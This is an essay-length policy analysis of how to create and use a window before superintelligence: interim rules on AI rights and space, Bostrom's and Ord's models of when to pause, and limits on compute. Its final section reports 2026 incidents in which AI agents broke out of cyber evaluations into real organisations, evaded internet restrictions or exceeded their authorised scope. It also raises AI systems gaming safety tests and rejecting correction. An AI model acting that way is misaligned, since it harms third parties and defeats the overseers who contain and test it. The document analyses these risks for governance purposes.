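Possible rights for AI differ in how hard they would be to take back. A ban on cruelty to AI would do little harm if AI turned out to feel nothing. The right to own property and make contracts could give AI a peaceful way to pursue its goals, but an AI that tried to take over would start with more resources. Voting rights are the riskiest. If each copy had a vote, 100 million human voters could outvote 30 million AIs, but the AIs would be the majority after doubling their number twice. A trial period wouldn't solve this, because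 the AIs could help decide whether they kept the vote.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had no clue what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like, so he recommends temporary laws on AI rights. The case is strongest for protections that people can easily extend or withdraw later. A plateau could be very useful here, because researchers could study systems that weren't changing every month, with help from AI that might understand consciousness better than they do. But if whole industries already depended on unpaid AI labour, a finding that the AI could suffer might come too late to change much.

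### Claims to resources in space

Large claims in space would probably stay open longest, because companies would need many robots and factories before they could use them. The first to use them could become overwhelmingly powerful without attacking anyone. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that captured a millionth of it would have a thousand times as much as the whole planet receives. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still owes much of its power to that land.

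Claims beyond the solar system could be permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that sending a one-kilogram probe to each of 10 billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the sun gives off in a minute. The probes would carry instructions and machinery for starting a new civilisation, and people on Earth would have no way to call them back. Star systems appear to be easier to defend than to attack, and if so, the first arrivals could keep them indefinitely.

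Existing law offers little protection. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't make clear which private uses of space resources it forbids, and American policy is very permissive. MacAskill suggests that any new space law or treaty include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or ownership of anything there. He thinks the clause might meet little resistance now, since officials don't expect rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years. But that disbelief also keeps them from discussing the subject seriously.

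He also suggests rules that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. It would then need six to seven doublings to match Earth's present economy. That would take nearly seven years at one doubling a year, but only a little over two if it doubled every four months, the fastest pace Binder considers possible without new inventions. Negotiators who waited for the 1% mark to start drafting could easily run out of time.

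### What to agree before a plateau

For a plateau to be useful, governments need interim rules that keep the main choices about the long-run future open and establish who will make them. They don't need to settle those choices in advance. The table lists the minimum for each of the three cases.

| Decision | Agree before the plateau | Work out during it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing power | A guaranteed share for each party, safeguards against coups and a way to check compliance | How to divide the rest |
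| Digital minds | No training AI to claim or deny feelings, and temporary protection from cruelty | Which AI systems can suffer and what rights they should have |
| Space | No claims beyond the solar system without international agreement, and limits on large claims within it | Who may use which resources, and for what |

Countries have used interim rules successfully before. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under temporary agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Talks on permanent terms started after five years, and those terms took effect four years later. A two-year plateau would end long before a process like that finished, so people would spend all of it under whatever agreements they had signed beforehand.

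The rules also need a clear starting point, because governments may not notice a gradual intelligence explosion until it is well under way. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments agree on a trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude leads, 26%, is a different measure, but it suggests that such a trigger could be close.

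Officials would also need good AI advice from the first day of a plateau. In 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive posts couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. If procurement and security rules took a year to change, half of a two-year plateau would pass before officials could get the advice they need to make good use of it.

Expiry dates for the interim rules need the same care. If the rules expired during a plateau, negotiators could replace them while AI was changing slowly. But governments would have to renegotiate everything when they had the least time if the rules expired just as new chips restarted growth, and the country with the most new chips would have the least reason to renew the rules.

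## Creating a window on purpose by pausing

A technical plateau might last ten years or never happen, and it might begin only after AI had become too capable to control. People can start a pause before that point, but they have to stop developers from continuing research that is still improving AI. They also have to decide how much delay is worthwhile, because a pause postpones any benefits of superintelligence too.

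### When to start

A pause could start at three points, each with its own advantage and weakness.

| Start of the pause | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI automates its own research | People still do essential parts of the work, so they can stop it | Safety researchers can't yet study the systems that matter most |
| When AI reaches about human level | Researchers can study such a system and use its help | Close rivals have a strong reason to keep going |
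| After a superintelligence exists, before wide deployment | Researchers can test the system they plan to release | A system that rejects correction may already be out of control |

Geoffrey Irving told Reed that governments should intervene now, and ideally would have done so already. He thinks fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow the most advanced AI development substantially. He isn't very worried that a pause would halt economic growth, because businesses are far from making full use of the models they already have. That is a good response to fears of a recession, but it doesn't address the medical advances that a pause might delay, which is the main drawback of pausing in the best-developed model of when to pause.

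### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting perspective, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

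In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. More generally, launching is better than never launching when

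x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

The 97% is a break-even point between launching now and never launching, so it doesn't mean people should accept such a risk. If another year of safety work could cut the risk from 96% to 48%, waiting would be far better.

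Bostrom's next model therefore lets people choose the launch date. Safety work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying of other causes. If g is the yearly cut and s = −ln(1 − g), the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + s). The table gives this threshold, followed by the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for five starting risks.

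| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

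Long waits make sense in this model only when the starting risk is high and safety work is fairly slow. If the work is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

In the 10% row, when the risk is 19%, another year of safety work would cut it by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each of them would otherwise have had an 81% chance of a very long life, so the expected loss from waiting would be about as large as the gain.

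Other assumptions change the best waiting time, but it isn't very long in typical cases. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years when people discount the future by 3% a year. If life after a launch is also twice as good, the best wait drops to zero. If people are moderately risk-averse as well, it is 1.1 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 17.9%.

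### How much depends on the premises

The model makes short delays look worse than they are. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, so that the average remaining lifespan is 40 years. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population, because most people alive today are decades from old age. With a death rate of 0.8%, the threshold in the 10% row falls from 19% to about 6%, and a starting risk of 20% justifies a wait of about 11 years instead of 8 months. The right figure is somewhat lower than 11 years, though still years rather than months, because today's population would get older and die faster during the wait.

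Leaving out future generations matters even more. In the model, a 20% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of a randomly chosen 20% of people. Anyone who cares whether humanity continues will think the first is much worse, because it could leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom leaves for future work the impersonal perspective, which counts people who might exist later. He notes that his earlier research showed even very long delays could be worthwhile from that perspective if they reduced existential risk.

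Suppose the goal is humanity's survival, other threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and a successful launch would remove those threats. If safety work cuts the remaining risk from AI by 10% a year, the same method implies that people should wait until that risk is just under 1%. From a starting risk of 20%, this would take about 29 years.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching against the dangers of waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who want to survive should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, a developer who would launch at any risk below 20% would wait at 30%, but would launch if a safety technique halved the risk to 15%, although humanity would be better off waiting.

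Bostrom's model also assumes that everyone shares in a successful launch. If a small group locked in its own power and kept the new medicine for itself, most people would have taken the risk for little or nothing. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer a shorter wait, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore make the best launch date earlier, provided they actually get the benefits.

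### Moving fast, then pausing briefly

In the models so far, safety progress is steady. Bostrom thinks it would come in a burst once developers had a system with the capabilities they planned to release. Until then, researchers could only work with weaker systems and general theories. Afterwards, they could probe how the actual system fails, raise its capabilities slowly, test ways of overseeing it and use its help. They would make the easiest improvements first, so progress would slow again.

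The table shows one version of this schedule and what it would do to a risk of 20% at the start of the pause.

| Part of the pause | Yearly cut in risk | Risk at the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Next five years | 5% | 8.1% |
| After that | 2% | Falls very slowly |

On this schedule, the best pause lasts 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. Each pause ends exactly when safety progress slows to its next rate. The recommended lengths therefore mostly follow from Bostrom's assumptions about how long each burst of progress lasts. He chose those figures to make the idea concrete, and nobody has measured them. If the first burst lasted two years instead of 3.6 months, the best pause could easily last that long too.

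Bostrom then adds the option of speeding up development before the pause. Suppose the system would normally arrive in five years, the risk starts at 20%, and safety work cuts that risk by 10% a year until the system arrives. If nobody changes the arrival date, the best plan is to pause for 3.6 months when the system arrives and launch at a risk of about 8.2%. If people could build the system immediately, the best plan would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5%.

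The faster plan adds about 2.2 percentage points of extinction risk, or about 180 million expected deaths, and brings the benefits forward by four years. At current rates, about 250 million people would die in those four years. On these figures, the faster plan is slightly better, but only if extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It assumes that most of the danger comes at release. According to METR's August investigation, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated inside a cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Holding back a release wouldn't have prevented that attack. A superintelligence that rejected correction could do far more damage during testing.

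Bostrom doesn't draw a precise line between AGI and superintelligence, because he thinks his argument doesn't depend on it. The difference matters a lot for a pause, since people can probably still overrule AI at about human level but would have to trust a superintelligence to let itself be studied. His reasons for a late pause are therefore much stronger if developers stop at about human level.

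Another version of his model adds safety tests and replaces a fixed launch date with a rule to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails. A system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test nine times in ten, and one with a 20% chance passes eight times in ten. Tests this weak can identify terrible systems but can't reliably tell those two apart. They would be even weaker if a misaligned AI recognised a test and behaved well on purpose, a possibility the model doesn't include. The rule also works only if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch after a bad result.

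The best pause would also be much longer if treatments for ageing arrived before superintelligence. With the schedule above and a death rate equal to that of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause for an 80% risk grows from 6.3 years to 18. If nearly superhuman AI instead made the world more dangerous, for example by spreading biological weapons, more people would die during the pause and the best length would be shorter.

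### Who would hold the pause

A leading developer could pause alone by using up its lead over its rivals. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, which would cover at most the first 3.6 months of his schedule and none of the year after that.

A government could impose a longer pause on every company in its territory. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. Development could also move to less careful countries. An international ban with effective checks might prevent that move, but it would give its enforcers great power. If the ban lasted too long, nobody could continue the work elsewhere.

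He suggests a limited alternative if the United States and China are in a close race. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. This is the most useful of his options for creating a window, because it could last longer than any company's lead and wouldn't require a permanent world regulator. The two countries would have to agree to it before either had much to gain by refusing.

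### Ord's case for a moratorium

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause, because people expect development to restart automatically when a pause ends. A moratorium would stay in place until society decided there was a compelling case for lifting it. He hasn't settled what the limit should be. It could be a cap on capability, on how much capability may rise each year, or on how much computing AI may use for AI research.

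Ord's reasons are safety and legitimacy. People who impose enormous risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence, and nobody has yet shown that superintelligence would be safe. He also thinks that neither Silicon Valley nor the West should decide before most of the world has seriously considered the question. If less than half of humanity wanted superintelligence, building it would be extraordinarily hard to justify. Bostrom's calculation leaves out this objection, so launching could come out as the best option even if most people opposed it.

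Ord points out that even a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. Ordinary causes kill 170,000 people a day, or about 80 million in a little over 15 months. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of up to about 15 months, even if we give no weight to future generations.

On Bostrom's schedule, the first 3.6 months of a pause cut a 20% risk by six percentage points, which easily justifies the delay. After 1.3 years, another year cuts the risk by only about half a point, too little to justify waiting. Bostrom's own reasoning supports a longer pause for anyone who expects safety research to keep making large gains or who gives substantial weight to later generations. Legitimacy is a separate reason, which would remain even if safety research had stalled.

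The main danger of a moratorium is that it might never end. Bostrom notes that people tend to put off an unpleasant step each time its date arrives. The officials in charge might also always be people who are not very old or very sick and can comfortably wait another few decades. Ord would accept placing the burden of proof on those who want to end the moratorium. A fixed date for a public vote on whether to continue it could keep that burden in place while making it harder for officials to extend the moratorium by doing nothing.

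Ord also warns that a moratorium could provoke a backlash or leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it lifts. But it might become easier to maintain as people got used to it and investors stopped betting on superintelligence. He compares this with human cloning, which most researchers avoid because they don't want to do it, not because inspectors watch every laboratory. The comparison is limited because superintelligence might give a country a decisive military advantage, which cloning a person would not.

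Ord thinks the same military stakes could lead the United States and China to cooperate. If one country came close to a technology that could neutralise the other's nuclear weapons, the other would have a strong reason to strike first. Leaders who understood this might prefer an agreement that neither side will build it. Ord expects such an agreement to become more likely as people see dangerous abilities in existing systems, but thinks a deal on self-improvement itself may be harder to reach quickly.

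### How a pause can shorten the next window

A halt to research doesn't stop companies from building data centres. The computing power used in the largest training runs has recently grown roughly fivefold a year. If usable computing power grew at about that pace during a two-year halt, developers would have about 25 times as much when they resumed. At the recent pace of AI progress, counting both chips and software, a 25-fold gain takes about 17 months, but after the halt it would arrive all at once.

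AI research would then restart much faster. By Davidson and Houlden's rule for adding researchers, 25 times as many AI researchers would make software progress about 2.6 times as fast, and the extra experiments that the new chips allow would speed it up further. If the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence would have taken a year without the halt, it would take less than five months after it. People would have two more years to prepare before the climb, but over seven months less during the climb itself, which is the most dangerous part.

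That can still be a good trade if they use the two years to prepare safeguards, agreements and inspectors, but not if they treat the halt as a solution and do nothing. Bostrom adds that better algorithms could also accumulate during the pause, and that society would miss the chance to learn from gradually improving AI. In an extreme case, dangerous systems might run on ordinary consumer hardware by the time the pause ended, and no government could control them.

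What builds up depends on what the rules restrict.

| Restriction | What still builds up | What inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| No public release of new models | Chips, algorithms and better models inside companies | Products on sale |
| No large training runs | Chips and algorithms | How large data centres use their chips |
| A cap on AI use in AI research | Chips, and algorithms that people find themselves | Work inside AI companies |
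| No new chipmaking equipment | Chips from existing factories | The few companies that make the equipment |
| No growth in the total stock of AI chips | Algorithms tested on existing chips | Chip factories, deliveries and data centres |

A ban on releases is the easiest to check, but it does the least to slow self-improvement, which comes from a company's own use of AI. A cap on AI use in research would target self-improvement directly, but inspectors would have to tell research from other work inside companies that have strong commercial reasons for secrecy.

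Ord suggests extending restrictions to the handful of companies that produce crucial chipmaking equipment. This would slow the build-up of chips without stopping it. If existing factories can make as many AI chips in a year as the world already has, the stock would triple over two years without any new machines. That is far less than a 25-fold increase, though improved chip designs would add further computing power. Only a limit on the total stock, combined with limits on training, would leave developers with roughly the same computing power at the end of the pause as at the start.

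A limit on the stock of chips is harder to verify. Nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers have taken into China, so inspectors would start without a reliable count. Future chips could report their location and shut down if someone blocked the signal, but older chips would need physical inspections. A hidden data centre also becomes more valuable during a pause, because even a modest one could let its owner overtake rivals who had stopped.

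Ord suggests that two countries could destroy equal numbers of AI chips in view of each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar during the Cold War when they agreed to reduce their nuclear bombers. Crews sawed aircraft in half and pulled the pieces apart on the runway so that the other side's spy planes could see them. Destroying chips is easier to confirm than leaving them idle, since an idle data centre can restart the day after the inspectors leave. It also reduces the stock available for a later race. It wouldn't reveal secret chips, but each round would show that both sides were willing to give up something expensive.

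### The voluntary pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. In August, after concluding that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

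Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) described a narrower response. After its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused more of its work in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

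These pauses are good evidence that a company will stop valuable work after a clear failure, but much weaker evidence that companies can create a window. The August pauses lasted weeks, less than the 3.6 months in the first part of Bostrom's schedule, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met its condition for resuming. The restrictions covered training, testing and use, so they did not stop computing power from building up. Competitors also kept going. One of the unreleased Anthropic models behind METR's estimate of a doubled pace finished training in September or October, around the time of OpenAI's broadest pause.

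Anthropic had already weakened its own commitment in February, when a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect without the pledge to pause development whenever the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. That condition makes commercial sense, because a company that stops alone may lose its influence to a less careful one. But it also means the company wouldn't be committed to pausing in a close race, when a pause would matter most.

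In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could tell the public whether a company had stopped and what it did before resuming, but they couldn't force a company to stop. Both companies left the pace of progress to agreements that didn't yet exist.

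Researchers from both companies joined a broader appeal the same month, in a paper with Hinton and others that calls for ways to pause or slow the automation of AI research if necessary (reported in Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). The paper also recommends making companies report incidents and meet safety requirements when they test powerful systems. The researchers say an intelligence explosion is far from certain, but they warn that if one begins, "the window for action may close".

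Olson reports a scenario in which a year's worth of advances could take a matter of weeks. If it took four weeks, a government that needed three months to agree on a pause would face AI more than three years' worth of advances ahead of the systems it had been discussing. Before the acceleration began, officials would therefore need the legal power to order a pause, inspectors who could enter data centres and an agreed trigger.
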